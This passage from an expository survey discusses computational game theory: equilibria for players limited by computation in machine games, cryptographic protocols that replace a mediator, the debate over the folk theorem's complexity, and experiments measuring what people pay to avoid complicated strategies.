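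Halpern and colleagues suggest that the lack of an equilibrium in these games may reflect a "computational arms race". They compare it to Bitcoin, a digital currency in which miners earn rewards for solving cryptographic puzzles. The puzzles get harder as computers improve, and miners keep buying better equipment. If each improvement gives rivals a reason to improve further, we shouldn't expect behaviour to settle down, and a theory that predicted a stable outcome would be wrong.

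But the puzzle game leaves out what miners pay for electricity and equipment. A miner stops expanding when another machine costs more than it is likely to earn. In Fortnow and Santhanam's largest-integer game, taking time lowers a player's payoff, and the game has an equilibrium that looks like an arms race, in which both players use up their resources and end up with almost nothing. So a model of an arms race can have an equilibrium.

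The non-existence proof also relies on games far larger than any a miner could face. If two machines run for n² steps, the proof requires a player to solve 121 puzzles, and a game has that many only when n is above 10³⁶. The machines would then run for more than 10⁷² steps. A better proof might lower these numbers, but the argument would still be about what happens as n grows without limit.

The other reading is that the definition of equilibrium is at fault. Polynomial time is a convenient stand-in for "feasible" when the choice of polynomial makes no difference, as in the coded envelope game. In the puzzle game, the player with the larger polynomial time bound wins, and the definition doesn't limit how large that bound can be. To predict the result, a modeller has to specify how much time each player has or how much using it lowers their payoff.

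## Equilibrium in games of several moves

Even when an equilibrium exists, it may depend on a plan that a player would abandon if they had to carry it out. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives both 0, or continue, which gives both 3.

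Suppose both plan to stop. Alice would get 0 instead of 1 by continuing, and Bob's plan doesn't affect his payoff because his turn never comes. These plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if Alice did continue, Bob would get 3 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so he would change his mind. Game theorists call a plan like Bob's an empty threat.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, rules out empty threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including points the players never reach. In this game, it requires both players to continue. If some moves are hidden, however, the best choice may depend on which history in an information set has occurred. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, therefore includes players' beliefs, which assign a probability to every history in each information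 set. From each information set onwards, the player's strategy must be a best response given those beliefs.

If play reaches an information set with positive probability, the strategies determine the beliefs there. For the other information sets, we suppose that players occasionally make mistakes, so that every move has positive probability, and take the limit of the resulting beliefs as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

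### Players who choose to forget

Information sets in a machine game depend on the machines that players choose, whereas in an ordinary game the rules determine them. If memory reduces payoffs, a player may sensibly pick a machine with too few states to record everything it has read. Halpern and Pass therefore treat all the histories that leave a machine in the same state as one information set.

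Sequential equilibrium has two definitions when players choose machines. In the *ex ante* kind, players commit to their machines before play, but each machine must be optimal at each of its states. In the *interim* kind, a player can reconsider at each state and switch machines.

In ordinary games where players remember everything, the two definitions agree, because changing the plan at one information set affects only the histories that pass through it. If players forget, a change that helps in one history may hurt in another. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a game by Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), which we can describe with a coin toss. The player sees the coin and then stops or continues. A player who continues then chooses left or right, but has forgotten how the coin landed.

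| Coin | Stop | Continue and go left | Continue and go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Tails | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan, which earns 3 on average, is to stop after heads and to continue and go right after tails. But a player who sees heads would like to continue and go left, for 3 instead of 2. Planning to do so from the start earns at most 2.5 on average, because the player would then have to either stop after tails or go left there too.

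It is also unclear what a player who changes plans would remember. A player who knows they are following the original plan can work out, when choosing between left and right, that the coin landed tails. A player who switched after heads would wrongly conclude the same thing unless they remembered switching. In a machine game, the machine's state determines what the player remembers.

Halpern and Pass turn the example into a machine game in which the player's type is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Machine M₀ outputs nothing on 0 and "11" on 1. Machine M₁ outputs "00" on 0 and "11" on 1, but it needs an extra state, which reduces the player's payoff by 0.75 for either type.

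| Machine | Payoff on 0 | Payoff on 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| M₁ | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 | 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 | 2.75 |

M₀ is the better choice before play, so it is a machine-game equilibrium. But after reading a 0, the player expects 2 from staying with M₀ and 2.25 from switching to M₁, so M₀ is not an interim equilibrium. M₁ isn't one either, because the player would switch to M₀ at the start. If these are the only two machines, the game has no interim equilibrium.

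M₀ is still an ex ante equilibrium. Under the ex ante definition, a switch at a given state counts only if it leaves complexity unchanged in runs that never reach that state. Switching to M₁ after a 0 doesn't count, because the extra state also adds to the machine's complexity when the type is 1.

The two definitions coincide if the complexity function is local, meaning that switching machines at a state does not change the complexity of runs that avoid that state. Running time is local. If M₁ lost 0.75 only on input 0, because it took longer there, it would average 3.125 and the player would choose it from the start. The number of states is not local, because every state adds to the complexity on every input. Halpern and Pass reply that states are like hardware, which a player cannot replace in the middle of a run. If players can switch only to machines with the same number of states, the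 two definitions coincide again. This restriction is reasonable for a computer, but a person who finds a problem harder than expected can use pencil and paper as extra memory.

Halpern and Pass also assume that a player reconsiders when first reaching a state. They say that if the player instead reconsiders at a random moment, some games with a local complexity function have a machine-game equilibrium but no interim equilibrium.

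### Threats that no machine needs to carry out

A cost on states removes some empty threats, as it did in Rubinstein's model, because players drop states they never use. Halpern and Pass prove that if every unused state lowers a player's payoff, every machine-game equilibrium is also an ex ante sequential equilibrium. The machines in such an equilibrium reach all their states with positive probability, so a player who could do better at one state could also do better overall.

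If extra states do not reduce a player's utility, an equilibrium machine may respond badly to inputs that never occur. Suppose a player earns 1 for repeating their type, which is always 0. A machine that reads the type and always outputs 0 is an equilibrium, but it would give the wrong answer if it read a 1. Halpern and Pass show that when players have finitely many machines to choose from, any equilibrium of this kind can be repaired without changing its outcome.

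This doesn't eliminate the bad equilibrium between Alice and Bob. Bob can choose a machine that stops without reading Alice's move. This machine has no state in which Bob knows that Alice continued, so he never has a reason to change his mind. Halpern and Pass find that if computation is free, both players stopping is a sequential equilibrium in both senses, although it is not one in the ordinary game.

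If states have a moderate cost, the result depends on how we label the moves. Halpern and Pass let the output 0 mean "continue" and any other output, or a missing one, mean "stop". The lowest-cost machine halts at once without output, which counts as "stop", and it is a sequential equilibrium for both players to use this machine. If a missing output meant "continue" instead, Bob's lowest-cost machine would continue, and no other machine would do better for him whatever Alice did. Alice would then continue too, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the result depends on how the modeller turns a game tree into a machine game, and they leave open which way is right. Until someone settles this, we cannot use the theory to determine which threats are empty in a given tree.

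### Strings that a player cannot interpret

A player with limited memory may treat different histories alike because its machine no longer stores what distinguishes them, whereas one limited to polynomial time may store every message exactly and still be unable to work out what it means.

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) shows why this makes subgame perfection hard to adapt. In its example, player 1 picks an n-bit string x and sends f(x), where f is a one-way permutation. Player 2 wins by naming x. If both choose at random, they are in computational Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as in the inversion game. But for each message, some machine has the right answer built in. If we require player 2's machine to be nearly optimal after every message, no polynomial-time machine qualifies.

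Gradwohl and colleagues show that it is too weak to require only that player 2's machine do as well as any other after almost all messages. They add a rule to the game that if both players send the message 0, each gets 2, and if only one does, each loses 2. Suppose both players plan to choose at random among the other messages, so that player 1 nearly always wins and gets 1. Player 1 would rather send 0, because player 2's best reply is also 0, and each would then get 2. Player 2's plan to answer 0 with another message is an empty threat, but the weaker requirement allows it because player 1 never sends 0 in equilibrium.

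Halpern and colleagues use the underlying game to decide which histories to group together. In the coded envelope game, commitments to 0 and to 1 form one group for player 2 if player 1's strategy makes them computationally indistinguishable. Player 2's machine then has to do well on average over the group, not on each string in it. At n = 128 there are 2¹²⁸ possible commitments. A machine that stores the right pick for one of them raises player 2's payoff on that string from 0 to 1, but raises the average payoff by only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

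In their definition, a profile M is a computational sequential equilibrium if two sequences exist. One is a sequence of profiles M¹, M², M³ and so on that approaches M, in which players make every legal move with some probability. The other is a sequence of numbers δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on that approaches 0. For every k, every player i, every group of histories I and every polynomial-time machine M′, there must be a negligible function ε such that, for all n,

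Uᵢⁿ(Mᵏ | I) ≥ Uᵢⁿ(Mᵏ with i switching to M′ at I | I) − ε(n) − δₖ,

where "| I" means that we average only over play that reaches the group. The term ε(n) allows for tiny gains from code-breaking, and δₖ allows for the players' occasional mistakes.

Their transfer theorem extends the one for Nash equilibrium. If a computational game represents an underlying game in which players remember everything, every sequential equilibrium of the underlying game translates into a computational sequential equilibrium. To prove this, they take the sequence of profiles with mistakes that supports the original equilibrium, translate each profile, and add a negligible probability of sending an arbitrary legal message. They then apply the argument for Nash equilibrium at each information set.

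In the translated equilibrium, players attribute anything unexpected to a move in the underlying game, except with negligible probability. Player 2 therefore assumes that player 1 chose a commitment key properly at random, and does not suspect an all-zero key. This assumption suits a designer who wants to show that honest play is stable, but a suspicious person might well try the all-zero key first.

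### Correlated play without a mediator

Cryptographers needed a definition of this kind for the problem that Dodis, Halevi and Rabin studied in 2000, which was how two players can do without a mediator who recommends moves. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction, where each can yield or dare:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

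A mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes other than a crash, at random with equal probability, and privately telling each driver only their own move. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding earns 4 on average and daring only 3.5. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield. Both drivers therefore follow the advice and average 5 each. An arrangement in which nobody gains by ignoring their private recommendation is called a correlated equilibrium.

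Dodis and colleagues let the players draw the recommendations themselves with a cryptographic protocol. If one player cheats, the other switches to a minimax strategy, which holds the cheater's payoff as low as possible. This makes honest play a computational Nash equilibrium. According to Halpern and colleagues, however, Gradwohl and colleagues objected that the punishment may also hurt the player who carries it out.

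Suppose each driver can also block the junction. A driver who blocks loses 10 and the other loses 5. If both block, each loses 10. Nobody would normally block, so the equilibria stay the same. But blocking is now the harshest punishment, and a driver whose partner has cheated would lose 10 by using it, so the partner can expect to cheat without being punished.

Gradwohl and colleagues propose threat-free Nash equilibrium, which excludes only those empty threats that matter to the other player. A player faces an empty threat if they could gain by changing their move, assuming everyone then plays on without empty threats. When Alice and Bob both plan to stop, Alice faces an empty threat, because if she continued, Bob would too, and she would get 3 instead of 1. Suppose instead that she gets only 0.5 if both continue, while Bob still gets 3. Bob's plan to stop is still not his best reply, so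 the pair of plans is not subgame-perfect. But it is threat-free, because Alice would get only 0.5 by continuing and gets 1 by stopping.

This solves the problem of built-in answers in the original game with the one-way permutation. A machine with x built in does better for player 2, but player 1 has no reason to send a message that helps player 2 win. To account for limits on computation, Gradwohl and colleagues turn a protocol into a sequence of ordinary games. Each game allows only strategies that polynomial-time machines can carry out and that break the code with at most some small probability. Every polynomial-time machine's strategy must eventually be allowed as the games grow.

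With this definition they replace the mediator for two players, but only when the correlated equilibrium is a mixture of Nash equilibria and no other such mixture gives both players more.

Halpern and colleagues show that a similar protocol gives a computational sequential equilibrium. Suppose the players want to choose at random from a list of ℓ Nash equilibria, where an equilibrium may appear more than once to give it more weight.

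1. Player 1 commits to a random number a from 0 to ℓ − 1.
2. Player 2 announces a random number b from the same range.
3. Player 1 opens the commitment, and everyone plays the equilibrium at position a + b on the list, starting again from 0 after ℓ − 1.
4. If player 1 refuses to open it, everyone plays the Nash equilibrium that is worst for player 1.

Neither driver can control the sum, because driver 1 chooses a before seeing b, and driver 2 cannot read a when choosing b. The punishment is now credible because it is a Nash equilibrium, so neither driver gains by refusing to take part in it. If driver 1 refuses to open the commitment, driver 2 dares and driver 1 yields. Driver 2 gets 7 from this, so he has no reason to block the junction. If an envelope replaces the commitment, the strategies form an ordinary sequential equilibrium, so the transfer theorem covers the version with the commitment.

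Players are limited to mixtures of Nash equilibria because the result is announced to everyone. The mediator's plan for the drivers sometimes has both of them yield, which isn't a Nash equilibrium. If both drivers knew that they had both been told to yield, each would dare. Mixtures of Nash equilibria give the drivers a total of at most 9⅓, compared with 10 under the mediator's plan.

Unlike Gradwohl and colleagues' protocol, this one works for more than two players and for mixtures that give both players less than another mixture would. For example, tossing a coin to choose which driver dares gives each driver 4.5, when another mixture would give each 4⅔. Few players would want such a mixture, so the extension to more than two players is more useful.

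### The dispute over the folk theorem

Players who meet repeatedly can punish each other in later rounds. The folk theorem is, roughly, that in an infinitely repeated game, any feasible average payoffs are possible in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than their minimax value. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when they reply as well as possible. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players enforce an agreed pattern of moves by punishing any departure from it forever.

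Repeated games have many equilibria, and for two players, a method that Littman and Stone gave in 2005 finds one in polynomial time. But Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that for three or more players, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game is as hard as finding one in a one-shot game with one fewer player. For two-player one-shot games, this problem is PPAD-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of problems where a solution always exists but is presumably hard to find.

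Their proof adds a third player, the kibitzer, to a two-player game. The kibitzer names one of the players and suggests a different move. If the suggested move would have earned that player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. There are no other payoffs. For example, if two players of rock-paper-scissors both choose rock 34 percent of the time, the kibitzer can name one of them, suggest paper and earn 0.01 a round on average.

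The three players' payoffs add up to zero, and Borgs and colleagues show that each player can always secure at least 0, so in equilibrium everyone averages exactly 0. The two original players can hold the kibitzer to 0 only by playing an equilibrium of their own game. Anyone who solves the repeated three-player game has therefore solved the two-player game.

Even computing how severely players can punish is difficult. Borgs and colleagues prove that with three players, approximating a minimax value closely is NP-hard. They assume that the punishers randomise independently, which also makes punishment weaker than if they could coordinate. Suppose two punishers and their target each choose 0 or 1, and the target gets 0 if both punishers choose the opposite of the target's number and 1 otherwise. If the punishers toss separate coins, they both pick the opposite number a quarter of the time,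 so the target averages 3/4, the lowest average they can force by choosing independently. If they share one coin toss that the target can't see, the target averages only 1/2.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that if efficient methods matter because players have limited computing power, we should also limit the deviations players can use. Polynomial-time players can then use public-key encryption to share a secret coin toss, even though every player sees every move. Anyone can encrypt a message with a player's public key, but only that player has the private key needed to read it.

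The strategy has three phases:

1. The players repeat a fixed series of moves whose average payoffs are close to those of a correlated equilibrium of the single game.
2. If a player departs from the series, the others send one another public keys through their moves, with some moves standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One of them picks a random seed, encrypts it for each of the other punishers and sends it in the same way.
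3. The punishers use the seed to generate a long series of pseudorandom choices, and coordinate their moves to hold the offender to the lowest possible payoff forever.

The offender sees all the messages but can't read the seed. If a polynomial-time offender could do noticeably better than the minimax value in the third phase, someone could use the offender's machine to break the encryption or to distinguish the pseudorandom choices from true coin tosses.

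The offender may still profit while the punishers exchange keys, so the players must be patient. Suppose the exchange takes 10,000 rounds, the offender gains at most 1 in each, and each round counts for at most one hundred-millionth of the total payoff. The offender then adds at most 0.0001 to its total payoff during the exchange.

Finding the strategy is quick because both the correlated equilibrium and the coordinated punishments are solutions to linear programming problems, which computers solve in polynomial time. For any polynomial q, the method produces strategies from which no polynomial-time player can gain more than 1/q(n) once n is large enough, where n is the largest number of actions available to any player. It relies on several assumptions:

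- secure public-key encryption exists;
- players' machines can remember private keys and other results from earlier rounds;
- players can deviate only to polynomial-time machines;
- the number of players is fixed, payoffs are whole numbers between fixed bounds, and the players are sufficiently patient.

Borgs and colleagues allow any deviation, and their machines remember only the history of moves. Both results are correct under their own assumptions. An offender with unlimited computing power could read the seed and predict the punishments, so the strategy would fail, as we would expect from the hardness result. For players limited to polynomial time, Halpern and colleagues have the better argument, because they apply the same limit to finding a strategy and to deviating from it.

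The strategy sets the length of its keys by n, so in a game with three actions the seed has three bits and the offender can guess it. Players could use longer keys, but exchanging them would take more rounds, and the players would have to be more patient to make up for the delay.

### Punishments that players are willing to carry out

Punishing someone forever may also hurt the punishers, so this strategy can rely on empty threats. Halpern and colleagues fix this by having everyone return to the agreed series of moves after a set number of rounds of punishment.

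In the earlier example, suppose the punishment lasts a million rounds. A player who departs from the series whenever it resumes gains at most 1 in each of 10,000 rounds and then gets about 0 for a million, averaging less than 0.01 a round. A punisher who gives up at most 1 a round loses no more than about 0.01 of the total payoff by completing the punishment. Neither gains much by switching. The punishment has to be long compared with the key exchange but short compared with the players' patience.

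Halpern and colleagues call the result a computational subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching to another polynomial-time machine after any history, whatever the players' machines have in memory. The definition covers every memory state because a player could deviate by rewriting their own memory. The strategy therefore needs a default move for a punisher who has lost the seed.

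Unlike computational sequential equilibrium, this definition doesn't average over messages, so it has to account for machines that have the right private key built in. After the punishers have sent their public keys, such a machine could read the seed and predict every punishment. Halpern and colleagues let the punishers choose new keys for each punishment, so knowing the old ones helps for only one limited punishment. The possible gain is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

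They also have to bound how much a deviation could earn, even though no polynomial-time machine earns the most. They show how to convert any machine that departs from the series into one that either follows it for a long time or departs every time it resumes. The new machine earns at least as much and still runs in polynomial time, so they only need to check machines of this kind.

Subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats, doesn't guarantee that machines can play best replies, even with no limit on running time. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) extends Nachbar and Zame's result to games in which players care about their long-run average payoff. Some of these games have a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which a machine can play one player's strategy, but no machine can play a best reply to it. The conditions for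 this are the same as for Nash equilibrium.

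## Whether computation costs explain how people play

People often cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, although both players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Pass argue that a small charge for memory can explain this, and that charges for randomness and taking in information can explain other behaviour that standard theory gets wrong.

### Tit for tat when memory has a price

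In their version of the repeated game, each player's machine receives the opponent's previous move as an input before it chooses. Tit for tat just copies this input, so it needs one state and no memory. (The automaton shown earlier needed two states because it had to store the move itself.) A machine that keeps track of the round does need memory, and its owner pays at least α for it. A payoff in round m counts δᵐ times its face value, where δ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the game lasts N rounds, with N greater than 2. Two players who use tit for tat are then in equilibrium if

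α ≥ 2δᴺ.

To prove this, we compare tit for tat with everything a player could do instead:

1. Defecting only in the last round gains 2 points, as before, and with discounting these are worth 2δᴺ.
2. A player who first defects in an earlier round k gains 2δᵏ, but the opponent defects in round k + 1, and the player then gets −3 or −5 instead of 3. Even if the player returns to cooperation and defects again in the last round, the total loss is at least 6δᵏ⁺¹ − 2δᵏ, which is positive whenever δ is above 1/3.
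3. No machine that uses memory can therefore gain more than 2δᴺ, and the charge cancels that gain.
4. A machine without memory cannot tell the last round from the one before, because in both its input is "the opponent cooperated". It can defect at random, but then it is at least as likely to defect for the first time in round N − 1 as in round N. If it first defects in round N with probability p, its expected gain is at most p(2δᴺ − (6δᴺ − 2δᴺ⁻¹)), which equals pδᴺ⁻¹(2 − 4δ). This is negative when δ is above 0.5.

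N must be greater than 2 because in a game of two rounds, a machine without memory could cooperate when it has no input and defect when it has one.

The smallest charge that works depends on the length of the game and on how patient the players are:

| Discount factor δ | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | 1.81 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

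With δ = 0.9, full cooperation is worth about 17.6 over 10 rounds and 26.9 over 50, so the charge is 4 percent of the total in the shorter game and 0.04 percent in the longer one. But people in a laboratory play all their rounds within an hour or two and have little reason to discount the later ones, so the charge has to be nearly as large as the whole gain from defecting in the last round, however long the game is. Halpern and Pass note that the argument works without discounting if the cost of memory grows without limit as N grows. But a counter needs only about log₂ N bits, so going from a thousand rounds to a million just doubles its size.

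Only one player has to find memory costly. That player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Halpern and Pass don't give a separate condition for this case, but the charge has to be higher than when both players pay for memory. The player who pays expects the other to defect in round N, and so would like to defect in both of the last two rounds. The charge must be at least 2δᴺ⁻¹ + 2δᴺ, which is 1.47 for 10 rounds with δ = 0.9.

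When using memory lowers both players' payoffs, the model predicts cooperation in every round, including the last. Many people in experiments instead cooperate early and defect at the end, so they must be keeping track of the round. A player who thinks the opponent may be committed to tit for tat has a reason to play this way even if using memory doesn't lower payoffs. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the parameters of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at first. This contradicts backward induction, which predicts defection regardless of the parameters. The finding is consistent with memory use lowering payoffs, but also with other theories in which cooperation depends on what players stand to gain.

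### Serving at random

A tennis server wants to be unpredictable, but choosing a direction at random takes some effort. Rock-paper-scissors can have no equilibrium when randomizing has a computation cost. Halpern and Pass's model of tennis does have an equilibrium, because predicting the opponent also has a computation cost.

In each of the game's ℓ serves, the server picks left or right, and the receiver either guesses the direction or passes. The receiver wins a point from the server for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and neither scores if the receiver passes. The server incurs a penalty larger than ℓ for using more than ℓ₀ coin tosses, where ℓ₀ is much smaller than ℓ. The receiver incurs no penalty for never guessing, a small penalty for using a machine whose size and running time stay below a limit T, and a huge penalty for using a machine that exceeds T in either.

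The server feeds ℓ₀ coin tosses into a pseudorandom generator and serves in the directions it produces. Suppose no machine within the limit can predict the next direction with probability above ½ + ε. A guess then earns at most 2ε on average. With 100 serves and ε = 0.01, guessing every time gains at most 2 points, so a charge of 2 is enough to make the receiver stop trying. The server then scores 0 in any case and has no reason to pay for more coin tosses. (Halpern and Pass set the charge at εℓ + 1, which also comes to 2 here. For 1,000 serves it would be only 11, while guessing could gain 20, so in general the charge should be at least 2εℓ.)

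Halpern and Pass offer this to explain a finding by Walker and Wooders (2001), who studied serves in championship tennis matches. Servers won about equally often in each direction, as equilibrium requires, but they switched direction more often than a random sequence would. In *Nash at Wimbledon*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders confirmed the excess switching using about half a million serves. It appears among both men and women, and on both first and second serves.

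The pseudorandom generator does not fit this evidence well. Its output should pass every quick test for patterns, and excess switching is about the simplest pattern. To exploit it, a receiver only has to remember the last serve and guess the other side. If the server switches 55 percent of the time, this earns 10 points per 100 serves under the model's scoring. In the model of tit for tat, players get the opponent's last move at no computation cost, so the cost that stops the receiver from exploiting the switching must come from something else. Halpern and Pass suggest a loss of concentration, which is plausible for someone facing a fast serve. But then the explanation depends on the receiver's concentration, and the server hardly needs a generator.

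Excess switching may be part of the best plan rather than a failure to randomise. If a serve works better or worse after another in the same direction, for instance because of muscle memory, the best plan depends on the previous serve, and successive directions will be correlated.

### Ignoring late evidence

Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to the first evidence they receive, and that many ignore new evidence once they feel sure enough. Halpern and Pass explain this with a game in which a single player guesses a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The player can first read a series of signals, each of which matches the bit with probability ρ > ½. Each signal read lowers the payoff by c, so a player who reads m signals gets 1 − mc for a correct guess and −mc for a wrong one.

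Suppose ρ = 0.7, c = 0.02 and the player decides in advance how many signals to read:

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Reading cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.02 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.06 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.10 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.14 | 0.734 |

The player should read only five signals, however many are available. Each further signal adds less to the player's accuracy but has the same cost, so for any positive c there is a point after which reading more isn't worthwhile.

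A player who can decide after each signal whether to continue does better still. With these numbers, the best rule is to stop as soon as one answer is three signals ahead. This takes 6.4 signals on average, gives the right answer 93 percent of the time and earns about 0.80. Unlike a rule that fixes the number of signals in advance, it also matches the observation that people stop listening once they are confident.

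However, the model explains only why people leave evidence unread. In the model, a player who has read five signals weighs them equally, so it cannot explain why someone who reads all the evidence still gives more weight to the first part.

### What people pay to avoid complicated rules

All these explanations assume a charge that nobody had measured. *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (Oprea, 2020) measured such charges directly. Its 275 participants, mostly students, carried out 14 rules, such as typing one letter until a certain other letter appeared on the screen and then switching. Each rule took 20 keystrokes. Participants then stated the smallest payment for which they would carry out each rule again rather than type the same letter repeatedly for $2. The amount above $2 is the price they put on the rule's complexity.

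Some of the rules have the same structure as well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although participants saw only letters:

| Rule | States | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at the first "defection" and never switch back | 2 | $0.69 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | $1.00 |
| Switch after three "defections", then start over after a "cooperation" | 4 | $1.23 |
| Four states with different instructions in each | 4 | $1.73 |
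| A longer description of tit for tat | 4 | $1.79 |

On average, each additional state added about $0.24 to the price participants put on a rule, and each additional transition added about half that. This supports Rubinstein's decision to assign a cost to states, and it suggests that transitions should have a cost too. Fear of making mistakes does not seem to be the main reason for these prices, since participants who made at most one mistake across all 14 rules still put $0.71 on the tit-for-tat rule.

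Other results fit poorly with the memory explanation of cooperation, because a player who wants to defect in the last round mainly has to count, and people put a low price on counting. The rule that counts to three has four states as an automaton, but people priced it about $0.50 below the rule with four different sets of instructions, as if it had two fewer states. Oprea also let some participants see the whole history of letters while others saw only the latest, and this made no significant difference to their prices. People seem to dislike handling different instructions more than remembering what has happened.

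Tit for tat also had a cost in Oprea's experiment, $1.00 more than constant cooperation. Halpern and Pass's proof allows costs for other kinds of computation only if machines as simple as tit for tat are exempt. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns exactly as much as one who also plays tit for tat. If tit for tat has any extra cost, the player should switch to constant cooperation, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

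The longer description of tit for tat bears on an assumption behind all machine games, that players know the simplest machine for the job. Participants could have replaced that rule with the simpler one, since the two always give the same output, but they priced the longer one $0.79 higher. Practice also changed the prices. After participants had carried out one of the most complicated rules ten times, those who had made few mistakes from the start lowered their price by about $0.48, which is roughly what two states add to the price. Replacing the letters in the rule with different ones removed about half of that reduction. A complexity function that fits a beginner may therefore be wrong for the same person after practice.

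### A counter on the screen

Halpern and Pass propose testing their explanation for cooperation by giving some players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If these players behave differently from players without a counter, this would suggest that remembering the round has a cost. Halpern and Pass note that competitive swimmers use counters that show how many laps are left.

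The model predicts that both players in this experiment will defect throughout if they can see a counter, because defecting in the last round then requires no memory and backward induction applies again. If people with a counter still cooperated in most of the early rounds, memory costs could not be the reason. A drop in cooperation would be harder to interpret, because a counter also draws attention to the approaching end.

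Nobody appears to have published this test. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes a related experiment in which one player learns the true number of rounds and the other receives a number five too low. Both know that the game will end, but the end is not common knowledge. This changes what players know about each other but not the effort of keeping count.

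The closest test of the idea uses a one-person decision problem. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, had people choose repeatedly between two options. The option a participant tried first always paid 65 points. The other paid a fixed amount that was equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100 points, and the participant could learn the amount only by trying it. After each choice, the task had a 10 percent chance of ending. The best plan is to try the other option on the second choice and go back only if it pays 0.

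In one group of 60, participants had to remember which options they had tried and the payoff of each. The software kept changing the keys and the screen layout so that participants could not use a finger or a screen position as a reminder. In another group of 60, the screen showed the payoff of each option once the participant had tried it. With this display, 72 percent of participants followed the best plan, compared with 35 percent without it.

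Participants without the display also seem to have simplified their plans deliberately. A plan that always starts with the same option needs one fewer state and earns just as many points. Among participants who understood the instructions well and played optimally, 75 percent used such a plan without the display, compared with 21 percent with it. Banovetz and Oprea also gave some participants a distracting second task, which doubled the time they took to decide but had no systematic effect on their plans. General difficulty is therefore not a good explanation for the simpler plans.

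This is good evidence that people simplify their plans when keeping track takes effort. Oprea found that a visible history made no difference, but that display only listed past letters, while this one sorted the information for the participant. A counter of remaining rounds would also keep track for the player, so it might well change behaviour.

### Costs can also discourage cooperation

In a game with no known last round, a player can defect without counting rounds, and cooperating is more complicated than defecting. Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, tested this by making the meaning of a move depend on the state of the game, so that a cooperative strategy needed more states. Participants then used cooperative strategies less and simple selfish ones more.

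Oprea used the measured prices to estimate what 18 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cost a player. The five cheapest were always cooperating, always defecting, defecting forever after the first defection, tit for tat, and a version of tit for tat that starts with a defection. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of earlier experiments, these five accounted for most of the strategies people used in almost every study. More complicated strategies became common mainly when the computer changed some moves at random, which makes forgiving strategies more valuable. Oprea made the comparison after the data had been collected and warns against firm conclusions, since players also have to guess what their opponents will do.

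Later work suggests the costs are large. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) cites an experiment by Guan and Oprea (2026) in which people gave up as much as 44 percent of their potential earnings to avoid strategies that were complicated to carry out.

People with limited computing power also make mistakes, which a charge for computation does not capture. In their own experiment, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues grouped participants by how consistently they made 25 choices between risky options, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. The most consistent group cooperated and earned more. The researchers attribute this to fewer slips in carrying out a chosen strategy, whereas participants with higher intelligence scores made fewer errors in responding to the other player's moves. Machine games leave out such slips, because the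 chosen machine always carries out its strategy.

### Charges chosen to fit

With the right charges, any strategy that a machine can play can be made an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass defend this result by arguing that changing strategies takes real effort. An experimenter can test this defence by imposing the cost of changing instead of inferring it from behaviour. *The Evolution of Cooperation* describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players pay to adjust their strategies.

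The reply does not settle whether the costs in Halpern and Pass's own examples are more than convenient choices, and those costs do not fit together well. A player incurs a cost to read each signal about a hidden bit but none to read the opponent's moves. If reading each move cost c, a player facing tit for tat could always cooperate, saving (N − 1)c and losing nothing. Extending the reading cost used to explain how people treat late evidence to the opponent's moves would therefore undo the explanation of cooperation. Any positive cost is enough to break the equilibrium, even though reading a move surely takes less effort than reading a newspaper article.

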